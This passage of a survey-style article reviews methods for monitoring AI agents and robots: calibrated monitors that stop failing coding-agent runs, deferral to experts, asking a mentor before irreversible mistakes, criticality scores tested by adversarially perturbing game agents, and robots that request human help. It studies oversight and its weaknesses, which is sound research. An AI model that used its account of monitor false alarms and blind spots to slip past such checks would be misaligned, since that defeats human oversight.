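Here X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, p is a reference firing rate, and λ is the size of the bet. Evidence grows when the monitor fires much more often than the reference rate, and the method intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α.

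Chen and colleagues tested this with Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, in which an agent tries to fix reported problems in real software. They used 180 runs for training and 120 for evaluation. In 31 of the 34 successful training runs, the share of steps so far on which the monitor had fired stayed at or below 68% from step 50 on. In at least 59 of the 146 failing runs, it stayed at or above 88%. They set the reference rate halfway between these two levels, at 78%. They set α at 0.01, so the method stopped a run when the evidence reached 100.

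With these settings, each step where the monitor fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77, so one quiet step cancels about four steps where it fires. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence doesn't reach 100 until step 73, so the method can't prevent an irreversible mistake before then.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. Within each class, successes and failures, future runs must resemble past ones. The learned monitor must also be stable, meaning that swapping a few training runs would rarely change its behaviour by much. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − β over the training data, the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded is at most

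δ₀ + e₀

The first term, δ₀, accounts for possible errors in learning from a limited sample, and the second, e₀, accounts for the bet. Lowering α shrinks only e₀. In an example from Chen and colleagues where δ₀ is 0.02, the bound is 3% when α is 0.01 and 7% when α is 0.05. A similar bound limits missed failures, but it becomes uninformative as α approaches zero because the method then almost never intervenes.

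Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the proofs, but a guarantee learned from 34 successes is weak. The search was allowed to let 10% of the training successes exceed the reference rate, and this allowance goes into δ₀. With 34 successes, perfect stability and β at 5%, the simplified bound is at least 36%. The exact bound is tighter, but an α of 0.01 still doesn't mean that only 1% of good runs will be stopped.

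On the evaluation runs, the method stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes:

| Measure | Training runs | Evaluation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped | 31.5% | 29.6% |
| Successes wrongly stopped | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| Tokens saved | 38.8% | 34.5% |

The false-alarm rate was more than four times as high on new runs as on training runs, but with only 22 successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The method removed more failures than successes, so the share of finished runs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, even though the number of correct runs fell from 22 to 19.

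Most of the runs were going to fail anyway, so stopping 32 at random would have caught about 26 failures, compared with the monitor's 29. Random choice would do at least as well as the monitor about one time in ten. The monitor did save tokens, but this is weak evidence that it can tell failing runs from successful ones. If a stronger agent failed on only 10% of its runs, the same error rates would mean that about four out of five stops interrupted a run that was going to succeed.

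Two of the runs had identical evidence because the monitor fired on all of their first 73 steps. One agent kept retrying an edit that couldn't work, while the other had already made the right change and would have succeeded. The learned rules partly explain why the monitor fired so steadily in both. One rule holds whenever the agent had made fewer than three edits by eight steps earlier, which is true at the start of every run. Another requires that the agent hasn't repeated itself much, which isn't a sign of trouble.

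Even the correct alarm would be of limited use to a reviewer. In the failing run, the edit first failed at step 17 because the agent was searching for text that wasn't in the file, but the alarm came 56 steps later. The training labels describe whole runs, so the monitor isn't trained to flag the step where a correction would help.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Calibration needs data from past runs, including failures if missed failures matter, but some failures are too harmful to allow just to collect data. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must learn without ever making an irreparable mistake. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise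 the product of these probabilities over all T steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help also approaches zero. This is stricter than the standard in most learning theory, where only the average loss per step has to fall towards zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million meets that weaker standard, which is far too weak if any one of those mistakes could be fatal.

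In general, an agent that asks its mentor about only a shrinking share of steps cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where the right action in one region gives no clue about the right action in the others. The agent never gets advice about most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain. This holds even if the mentor never makes a mistake and the agent knows in advance which situations it will face.

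The problem becomes solvable when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and favours those that match the mentor's answers to occasional random questions, which limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, the agent also checks before acting whether the mentor has ever recommended the proposed action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not.

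The original result covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends it to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. Some earlier definitions compared the two only from wherever the agent had ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap could count as performing perfectly.

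The number of questions can still be very large. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, this gives about 32,000 questions for a million steps when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The share of steps that need a question falls as T grows, but very slowly. Plaut and colleagues say in the later paper that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

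This theory assumes a mentor who is much more dependable than a real reviewer. The mentor answers every question before the agent acts and always follows the same policy, no matter how many questions came before. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor would.

The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably, which remains an open problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which look almost the same but should count as different situations if the risk of cancer jumps above 3 mm. Likewise, the deletion on the full disk looks like any other clean-up unless the agent's description of the situation includes whether a backup exists.

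### Learning to defer

An agent can use unfamiliarity to judge when it might be wrong, but not whether the person it asks would do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model together with a rule for handing cases to an expert, using examples of the expert's decisions. The training penalises the model's mistakes on cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on cases it hands over. The ideal rule hands over a case when the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

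Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about each of two cases, while an expert has a 95% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. A confidence threshold treats the two cases alike, but a good deferral rule hands only the first to the expert. A limited review budget should go to the cases where the expert's advantage over the model is largest, which are not necessarily the ones where the model is least sure.

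*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a survey of 50 works, reports that plain confidence thresholds are enough only under restrictive conditions. It also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. To learn when a particular person would improve the result, a team needs a record of that person's decisions on similar cases, which it won't have when it starts supervising a new agent.

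### When the conditions change

All the calibrated guarantees assume that future runs resemble past ones, but agents and their tasks change quickly. Longer runs alone can raise the false alarm rate above the level a threshold was calibrated for. If each step of a successful run has a 0.025% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 5% of 200-step runs will trigger a false alarm. About 14% of 600-step runs will, even though no step has become more suspicious.

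The guarantee still holds when a new set of tasks has more failures, as long as its successes look the same as before. *E-valuator* and *Learn then Bet* both measure false alarms only among successful runs, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. However, the share of flags that are real changes, and with it the number of failures a given budget will find.

Intervening also makes recalibration harder, because once reviewers stop or correct a flagged run, they can't learn how it would have ended. If they recalibrate only on the runs they left alone, the sample will lack the successful runs with the highest scores, and the new threshold will be too low. Where the risk is acceptable, they can reduce this bias by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue untouched.

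One error can also cause many flags, because later steps that build on it may score highly too. If each of the 80 errors found in the earlier example raised 20 flags, those errors alone would take 1,600 of the 2,000 reviews. Ranking steps after the run has the same weakness, since the top ten may all stem from one mistake. Grouping neighbouring flags into a single review saves time, but it can hide a second, unrelated error. The whole-run guarantees do not limit repeated flags, because they count a run with fifty flags the same as a run with one.

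The guarantees also don't cover a reviewer who gets tired. Suppose a strict threshold produces 500 flags containing 60 real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those errors, or 48. A looser threshold produces 2,000 flags containing 80 real errors, but if the extra work lowers the reviewer's correction rate to 50%, only 40 errors get corrected. The looser threshold leads to more corrections only if that rate stays above 60%, so choosing between them requires measuring the reviewer as well as the detector.

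## Experiments in games

Researchers have tested importance scores in games in two main ways. One is to disturb an agent's play at chosen steps and measure how much worse it does, which shows whether the steps with high scores are those where a bad action does a lot of harm. The other is to give a learning agent a limited amount of advice and compare rules for when to give it, which shows whether advice helps more at those steps than elsewhere.

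### Disturbing the agent and measuring the damage

The first approach grew out of research on sabotage. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin, Hong and colleagues tried to make game-playing agents lose while interfering as rarely as possible, so they interfered only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. Other researchers turned this into a test of importance scores. They disturbed an agent at the steps each score ranked highest and judged the best score to be the one that led to the largest loss. This test can't reveal critical steps that a score ranks low, because the researchers don't disturb those steps.

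Grushin and colleagues measured the damage at low-scoring steps as well. Written as a formula, their true criticality is

c(t, n) = E[R | the agent plays on] − E[R | n random actions, then the agent plays on]

Here t is the step, n is the number of random actions, and R is the total reward from step t onwards, discounted by 1% per step. In the Pong example where moving up is worth 0.60 and moving down −1, a random choice between them is worth −0.20 on average. If the agent was going to move up, one random action lowers its expected reward by 0.80. When the ball is far away and the moves are worth 0.60 and 0.58, a random action lowers it by only 0.01.

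The researchers replay the game from step t once with the agent's own actions. They then replay it at least ten times with n random actions first, continuing until they are 95% confident that the average loss is within 0.2 of the true value. Each replay stops after 459 steps, because any later reward would count for less than 1% of its full value.

Replacing the agent's action with the worst one is not necessarily a stricter test, because the agent's own values determine which action counts as the worst. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent may be unaware of its own failings. An action it considers terrible may therefore be harmless.

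The variance of the results, which Karino and colleagues used as a score, can also mislead. Suppose an agent has 21 actions. Its own choice earns 100, and the other 20 each earn −100. On average, a random action earns about 190 less than the agent's choice. If the actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, and the agent still chooses the one that earns 100, a random action earns only 100 less on average, yet the variance is about twice as high (3,667 compared with 1,814).

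### From a quick score to a safety margin

Grushin and colleagues needed about a week of computing to measure true criticality for two agents in each of two games. During play, they use proxy criticality, which is any quickly computed score that tends to rise with true criticality. The agent trained with APE-X estimates Q-values, so its proxy is the value gap. The agent trained with A3C produces a probability for each action, so its proxy is the gap between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities.

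To test how well the proxy tracks true criticality, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and game and measured both at one step per episode. In half of the episodes, they picked the step at random. High proxy scores are rare, so in the other half they chose steps to cover the whole range of scores. For each proxy score, they estimated a bound that true criticality exceeds only 5% of the time.

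These bounds give the safety margin, the number of random actions in a row the agent can take before the expected loss passes a limit set by the user. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and, at the current proxy score, the bound on the loss is 0.1 after one random action, 0.3 after two and 0.9 after four. The safety margin is then two. The true margin might be three, but the researchers tested only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 actions. Once they have built the table, finding the margin during play takes a single lookup.

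The bounds held up reasonably well on new data. They should fail 5% of the time, and on 200 test steps they failed between 0% and 7%, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. However, the bounds can hold even when the proxy is poor. In the shooting game Beamrider, many steps with the highest proxy scores had a true criticality near zero, at least for up to four random actions. In Pong, A3C's proxy underrated a range of important steps, even though the agent won almost every point.

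Like the guarantee in *E-valuator*, the safety margin can hold even when the proxy score is a poor measure of criticality. But if many steps with a low proxy score turn out to be critical, the method has to assign a small margin to every step with a similar score. Safe situations then look dangerous, and a reviewer who relies on the margins gets more false alarms.

### The steps before the agent is destroyed

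In Beamrider, the agent pilots a ship and loses when the enemy destroys it. Grushin and colleagues looked at the last steps before this happened in 100 episodes. On the step just before destruction, the proxy score was among the top 5% of all scores in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. A score with no connection to the danger would have managed about 5%. (The abstract credits the 47% to the smallest safety margins, but the experiment measured it with proxy scores.)

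Nobody intervened in the experiment, so it doesn't confirm the abstract's suggestion that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors. It is also unknown whether a better action was still available one step before destruction. The researchers list a study with human supervisors as future work.

The safety margins are also informative about how early a warning would come. With a loss limit of 0.5, the average margins were:

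| Agent | One step before | Two steps before | Four steps before | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |

APE-X still had an ordinary margin four steps before its destruction, so the warning came only in the last two or three steps. A3C's margin was already low at four steps. Atari games run at about 60 frames per second, and researchers commonly let each action last four frames, so four steps take about a quarter of a second. That is too short for a person to look up, let alone take over. A backup program could perhaps react in time, and an analyst reading the record afterwards would have no deadline.

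The top 5% of steps is also a long list, with 100 steps in a 2,000-step episode. Only one of them can be the last step before destruction, and many of the others may be moments when the agent handled real danger well.

### When the agent's own action is the mistake

True criticality is a flawed guide for reviewers because it is low when the agent is making a serious mistake. Suppose the ball in Pong is close and the agent moves down, which is worth −1, when it should move up. A random action would be worth −0.20 on average, so true criticality is −1 − (−0.20) = −0.80. It is negative because acting randomly would be better than moving down. A reviewer could save the point, but true criticality ranks this step below one where the choice of action makes no difference.

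Grushin and colleagues reply that the proxy often stays high at such steps because the agent has learned from many similar situations that the choice matters, even if it chooses badly this time. If it swaps the values of up and down, for instance, the gap between them is still 1.60. This is a false alarm when measured against true criticality, but a reviewer would want it.

The Beamrider results only partly support this reply, because the proxy was outside the top 5% immediately before 53% of A3C's losses and 78% of APE-X's. The reply also assumes that the agent knows something is at stake, which the coding agent with the full disk did not. Comparing random actions with the best possible play, instead of the agent's own play, would remove the flaw, but Grushin and colleagues rejected this definition because it requires finding a near-perfect policy first.

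A simpler way to find an agent's mistakes is to force it to do something else and see whether the result improves. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, did this at every step of selected episodes. They made the agent take a different action and then let it continue normally. They wanted to explain good behaviour, so they looked for episodes in which every alternative turned out worse. A reviewer would look for steps where an alternative turned out better, because a correction there would have helped.

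To choose the episodes, they scored each one by its average importance:

episode importance = average over all steps of (value gap × closeness to the goal)

They estimated closeness to the goal from how much reward the agent could still expect, relative to the final state. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they ranked episodes recorded throughout an agent's training. The five with the highest combined scores took 319 steps on average and earned 207 points. The top five by value gap alone earned 117 points, and all ran until the 1,000-step limit. Some of the forced alternatives in the episode chosen by the value gap improved on the original.

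Clifford and colleagues consider this a weakness of the plain value gap. But a reviewer looking for failures might prefer its ranking, since an episode in which the agent spends 1,000 steps failing to land is more worth reviewing than a clean landing. Multiplying by closeness to the goal ranks the struggling episodes lower. The method is also less informative for a fully trained agent, whose episodes are nearly all alike.

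### Learning critical moments from recordings

The scores described so far come from the agent's own values or probabilities. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, instead trained a separate system, the Deep State Identifier, on videos of past episodes and their final rewards. It doesn't need access to the agent's actions or inner workings.

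The system's predictor learns to estimate the total reward from the whole video. Its detector then gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1, and is trained with three aims. The frames it keeps should be enough to predict the reward, there should be few of them, and the frames it discards should be useless for the prediction. All three aims are necessary. Without the third, for example, the detector marked no frames as critical.

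In a maze where the agent has to fetch a key before it can open a locked door, the detector gave an average weight of 0.88 to the moments around opening that door and 0.54 to ordinary moments. Its weights also depended on what had happened earlier. The moments around opening other doors got 0.81 if the agent was carrying the key and 0.67 if it wasn't.

In most games, unlike in designed mazes, nobody knows which moments matter. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the detector in Pong by disturbing the agent in the 30 states the detector ranked highest. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points. EDGE, an earlier method that also uses the agent's actions and policy, had produced a drop of 65 points.

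But a detector trained on one agent did worse than random selection on another, even when the two agents differed only in the random seed used for training. Disturbing the detector's top 30 states lowered the new agents' win rates by 31 to 40 points, while disturbing 30 random states lowered them by 50 to 63. Training the detector on recordings of several agents fixed the problem, with drops of 77 to 85 points. A team that regularly updates its agent therefore has reason to retest the detector after each update and to train it on several versions.

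A frame can also help predict the result without being a good place to intervene, for example when the ball has already passed the paddle. The disturbance test partly addresses this problem, because disturbing hopeless states would not lower the win rate. But the test shows only that the top 30 states matter as a group, not which of them matter individually.

### How a score changes during training

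An agent can get better at a task while its importance score gets worse. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked one such score, the variance of an agent's Q-values, during training. In their first experiment, agents had to cross a maze through a narrow gap between two cliffs. They lost 1 point for hitting a cliff and gained 10 for reaching the goal. Five agents reduced their exploration on a fixed schedule, and five reduced it only when their average reward improved.

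Both groups earned about the same reward, and both visited the gap around 6,000 times in 2,000 episodes. The gap stood out as critical throughout training in the adaptive group, but only early in training in the fixed-schedule group. The researchers call this "unlearning" criticality. Such an agent may still cross safely, but a reviewer who used its score would get no warning at the gap.

The pattern was similar in a highway simulator. The researchers designed four dangerous traffic situations and scored them at regular points in training. With the fixed schedule, the scores in all four situations peaked around the 1,000th episode and then declined, even as the agents' driving kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, the score declined in only one.

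It isn't clear why this happens. In the maze, the agents that lost the information had tried the fatal moves more often than the others, at least for the first 750 episodes, which counts against the idea that agents forget how bad a move is once they stop making it. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the right kind of variety in experience matters more than the amount. They also caution that a high variance may reflect uncertainty instead of criticality, in which case some of the decline could mean that the agents became surer of their values. With five agents per group, the experiments show that a score can fade while performance holds up, but not how common this is.

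### Small errors instead of random ones

Random actions are a poor approximation of the mistakes a capable agent makes. A robot arm stacking cubes may be a few millimetres off, but it won't suddenly swing sideways. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the disturbance method to robots. Instead of using random actions, they trained a second program to add small errors to the robot's movements and make it fail as often as possible. A step's score is how much the expected chance of failure increases when this program interferes at that step.

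This answers the objection that an agent may not know which of its actions is worst, because the second program identifies the worst action by trial and error. The researchers also measure the damage relative to what a human demonstrator did at that step, so a mistake by the robot doesn't lower the score as it lowers true criticality. As a result, they can score only situations that appear in the demonstrations.

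In a simulated task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before contact. A slight misalignment at this point makes the robot drop the hammer later, even though little appears to be happening. The variance of the Q-values and the gap between the best and average action both peaked later, during contact. These two scores are calculated over every possible action, including many that the robot would never take, and they need accurate Q-values for all of them.

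Ciftci and colleagues then used the scores to decide which parts of the demonstrations a robot should practise most. The average success rate over four simulated tasks was 48.5% when every step counted equally and 61.5% when the robot concentrated on steps where small errors do the most damage. Weighting by the variance of the Q-values gave 49.2%, and weighting by best minus average gave 46.0%. Concentrating on the steps most sensitive to error made no real difference on one of the four tasks, inserting a peg. With a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% on one task and from 56% to 88% on another, with 25 attempts at each.

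This is good evidence that the score finds steps where precision matters. The researchers also propose using the score to trigger interventions while a robot is working, but they haven't tested that. Their method requires the robot to fail repeatedly during training, which is acceptable with cubes and tape but not with anything fragile or dangerous.

### Spending a limited supply of advice

The advice experiments are older, and most used simpler learning programs than today's. Torrey and Taylor ran theirs in 2013 with Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. Over 1,000 training episodes, the teacher program could give its student up to 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one good episode.

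The simplest way to use this budget is early advising, which gives all the advice at the start, when the student knows least. Importance advising gives advice only when the value gap is large, and mistake correcting also requires that the student be about to choose the wrong action. Overall, mistake correcting led to the fastest learning, followed by importance advising and then early advising.

The difference between the last two was small and not always statistically significant. When the teacher and student used different learning methods, importance advising was sometimes no better than early advising. When a weaker teacher advised a stronger student, neither method clearly beat giving no advice. Mistake correcting still helped, and the student eventually outperformed its teacher.

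The comparison is also slightly biased towards importance advising. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of programs and reported the best one. With a threshold of zero, importance advising is the same as early advising, so its best result across a range of thresholds is unlikely to be worse than that of early advising. A reviewer supervising a new agent would have to set the threshold before seeing the results.

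In Pac-Man, the teacher that predicted the student's actions, instead of having the student announce them, usually did better than importance advising. Its predictions were right about 80% to 86% of the time in most pairings. When accuracy fell to 61%, because the teacher and student represented the game differently, it did slightly worse. In the car-on-a-hill task, where predictions were much less accurate and single moves matter less, it had no consistent advantage.

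Early advising has since looked better than it did in 2013. Torrey and Taylor's students used a short list of hand-made features, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, while later students used neural networks. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes early advising as a very strong method for neural-network students, especially when the budget is small. Good examples at the start help stabilise the values the network is learning.

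This matters less for reviewing a finished agent. A correction early in training can improve everything the student does afterwards, but a correction to an agent that isn't learning improves only the current run, so the reviewer has no reason to use up the budget early. Mistake correcting doesn't depend on the agent still learning, so its advantage carries over better to finished agents.

### Counting the teacher's attention

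Amir and colleagues had objected to constant monitoring, and in 2016 they returned to Pac-Man and counted the states the teacher had to look at. Their main comparison was between a teacher that watched constantly and one that looked only when the student called, both using mistake correcting. The student called when its own value gap was large, and the teacher then decided whether the state was really important and whether the student was about to make a mistake.

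The teacher that watched constantly looked at 72,382 states before its advice ran out. The teacher that waited to be called looked at 64,711, about 11% fewer, and its student learned just as well. But the teaching period lasted about 50 episodes longer. Whether looking at fewer states or finishing sooner matters more depends on the setting. Someone sitting in a self-driving car is there anyway and would welcome fewer interruptions, while an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot would rather finish sooner.

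The 11% saving is modest, partly because the student called the teacher in about half of all states. It had trained alone for only 100 episodes, so it judged poorly which states were important, and most of its calls were false alarms. When the student had trained for 300 episodes, calls saved the teacher from looking at 92,163 states, and the teaching period was only 10 episodes longer. That saving is more than the total number of states the constantly watching teacher looked at in the first experiment. A better student makes fewer mistakes, so a teacher who watches constantly has to wait longer to see one. The advice also helped less by then, because the student had less to learn.

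When the student alone decided when to receive advice, the teacher had much less work, looking at no more than 6,359 states under any of these rules. The students improved more than without advice, but considerably less than with a teacher who watched constantly. After 200 episodes of teaching, the student with that teacher averaged 3,056 points per game, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule.

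### Why calls based on uncertainty did badly

Amir and colleagues also tried a student that called its teacher at random half the time. The teacher had to look at more states than when the student called in states it judged important, and the student learned less. The student's judgments of importance were therefore useful, even though they were poor.

Two other students learned more slowly than the random caller and took up more of the teacher's attention. One used Clouse's uncertainty rule and called when the gap between its Q-values was small. The other called when the current state was unlike any it had seen.

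Under the first rule, the student often called when the gap was small only because nothing was at stake. The teacher then saw that the state was unimportant and gave no advice. The student rarely called in states with large gaps, where one wrong turn could lead it into a ghost, whereas random calls reached half of those states. Unfamiliar states may also be unimportant, and the student's measure of similarity was crude.

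Unfamiliarity became a more useful basis for calls when the student had a gap in its experience. In one experiment, the student first trained in a version of the game without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. When the student moved to the full game without advice, it never learned to use the pellets. States near power pellets were both unfamiliar and important, so calls based on unfamiliarity did relatively better and required much less attention than calls based on uncertainty. Calls based on importance still worked best.

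Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty and unfamiliarity to be the better signals when mistakes are rarely permanent. Their example is a robot that maps new territory and can immediately reverse any move. Few of its individual decisions are critical, so help is most useful where the robot has the least information.

*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) later tested having the student ask for advice when its epistemic uncertainty was high, meaning the uncertainty that comes from not having learned enough. This worked better than importance advising, random advice and no advice in a simple grid world, and even in Pong, where a wrong move can lose a point.

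The two results probably differ because the researchers measured uncertainty differently. Da Silva and colleagues' student makes several separate estimates of each Q-value and asks for help when those estimates disagree. It doesn't rely on the gap between its Q-values, so it doesn't ask when all the estimates agree that two actions are equally good.

Disagreement doesn't measure how much is at stake. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, combined the student's disagreement score with a criticality score that a person had designed for Pong before training. When each score had to pass its own threshold, the student learned faster at first but ended up slightly behind a student that used disagreement alone. The student did much better when the two scores were multiplied than when they had separate thresholds. This supports multiplying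 uncertainty by importance, though the evidence comes from five training runs in a single game.

### Teachers that were programs

In the experiments by Torrey and Taylor and by Amir and colleagues, the teachers were programs, not people. They could judge a state instantly, they never got tired or distracted, and the game didn't move on while they decided. The students always followed their advice. The results therefore show which steps are worth a reviewer's time if the reviewer is close to ideal.

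A person who needed one second per state would take about 20 hours to watch the 72,382 states and 18 hours to respond to the calls. Being called away from other work in half of all states might well be more tiring than watching continuously, which would cancel out the two hours saved. Amir and colleagues recognise that switching attention is a burden, and their teacher keeps watching after it gives advice until the student acts correctly by itself. But they measured only the number of states watched and the length of the teaching period, so their results leave out the burden of each interruption.

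## Robots and learning agents that ask people for help

The Pac-Man experiments left out the burden of interrupting people because their teachers were programs. Robotics researchers can measure some of that burden, since a person can take over a robot arm partway through a task. In many of their experiments, the robot learns by imitating human demonstrations, and whenever someone takes over, it adds the corrections to its training examples. Help can therefore rescue the current attempt and improve later ones.

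### Asking within a budget

A person who decides when to step in has to watch the robot all the time. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead calls for help when either of two scores, novelty or risk, passes its threshold. Novelty is how much several policies trained on different samples of the demonstrations disagree. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task if it continues alone, with successes further in the future counting for less.

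Both the novelty and risk scores are needed because a familiar moment can still be difficult. In the main task, the robot picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. It has seen many demonstrations of the final approach, so novelty is low, but a small error there jams the ring. In unfamiliar positions, the risk estimate is based on little data, so novelty is the safer guide.

When the ring is wedged against the cylinder, risk is high even though the value gap may be low, as with the robot that can't thread a needle. But risk is also high in hopeless states, so a high score doesn't show which of the two situations the robot is in.

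The user sets the thresholds by choosing a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps. Each threshold is the value that its score exceeded in 1% of the states the robot has visited so far. Because the 1% applies to each score separately, the total can reach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered a call on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so a supervisor who could spare only 1% would have received more requests than they could handle. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to what the person is doing and its risk is below the median. Making this condition stricter than the one for calling keeps control from switching back and forth.

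After 10,000 steps of training with a human helper, the robot threaded the ring without assistance in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when the person had watched and chosen when to intervene, and in 48 with LazyDAgger, an earlier method that calls a person when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's. A robot trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 24, even with extra demonstrations to make up for the missing help. Removing either novelty or risk from the criteria for asking for help reduced the result to 49. When the trained robot could still call someone, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, averaging 1.35 calls per attempt. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the advantage over having a person watch and choose when to intervene was small (12 of 15 attempts succeeded, against 10).

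Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the helper as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interruptions per attempt, I is the number of actions the person takes each time, and L is the time lost in switching attention, counted in actions. During training, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 0.88 times per attempt and needed 43.6 actions. LazyDAgger interrupted 1.46 times but needed only 13.2. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each interruption costs more than about 52 actions' worth of time. Rare, long interventions suit someone who is busy with other work, while an operator who is already at the controls may prefer short ones.

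Ten people supervised three simulated robots at once. Between calls for help, they played a memory-matching card game, which stood in for other work. They didn't play when they had to watch the robots and choose when to intervene. LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, which makes shorter, more frequent calls.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
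| Person watches and decides | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People completed more robot tasks when they played cards and answered ThriftyDAgger's requests for help than when they gave the robots their full attention. Watching three robots at once is hard, and participants found it more frustrating than answering the requests. The study is small and covers only one kind of task. The robots also stood still until someone responded, so a slow response wasted time but did no damage.

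### Asking what the person meant

A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for such cases. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability is above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

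The cut-off is calibrated on 400 example scenarios whose right answers are known. For a success rate of 85%, it is set so that the right option's probability exceeds it in roughly 85% of the examples, with a small margin for the limited sample. With a cut-off of 0.3, for example, the robot asks if the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. If the model assigns 0.80 and 0.12, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability given to the right option at any step, much as *E-valuator* uses the highest score in a run.

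In one test of KnowNo, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and the researchers told the language model only some of those preferences. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, KnowNo succeeded 74% of the time and asked for help at 58% of steps, while a robot that never asked succeeded 38% of the time. A simpler method, which kept adding the most likely options until their probabilities reached a set total, did about as well, with a 72% success rate, but it asked for help at 72% of steps. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person had to be available nearly every time. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, and clearer instructions should lead to fewer questions.

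The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. Switching to GPT-3.5, which handled the multiple-choice format poorly, left the share of correct plans at 87%, but the robot asked questions in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. With a worse model, the person therefore has to answer more questions for the guarantee to hold.

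The guarantee also requires correct answers. The researchers assumed throughout that the helper answered faithfully, and in the food-sorting test they simulated the person's preferences. If a real person answered one question in ten wrongly, the success rate of a robot that asked for help in two-thirds of its tasks could fall by up to seven percentage points.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with robots that understand the request but can't carry it out. The robot draws ten possible action sequences from its policy, and a learned simulator predicts how each would end. A language model then compares descriptions of those endings with the instruction. If one ending fits, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks a question. If none fits, it asks a person to take the controls.

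They compared the share of steps that needed a real person's help under this method and two others:

| Method | Cup into a bin | Block into a hole | Simulated nut onto a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, ask or hand over | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Person watches and decides | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Robot calls when several policies disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

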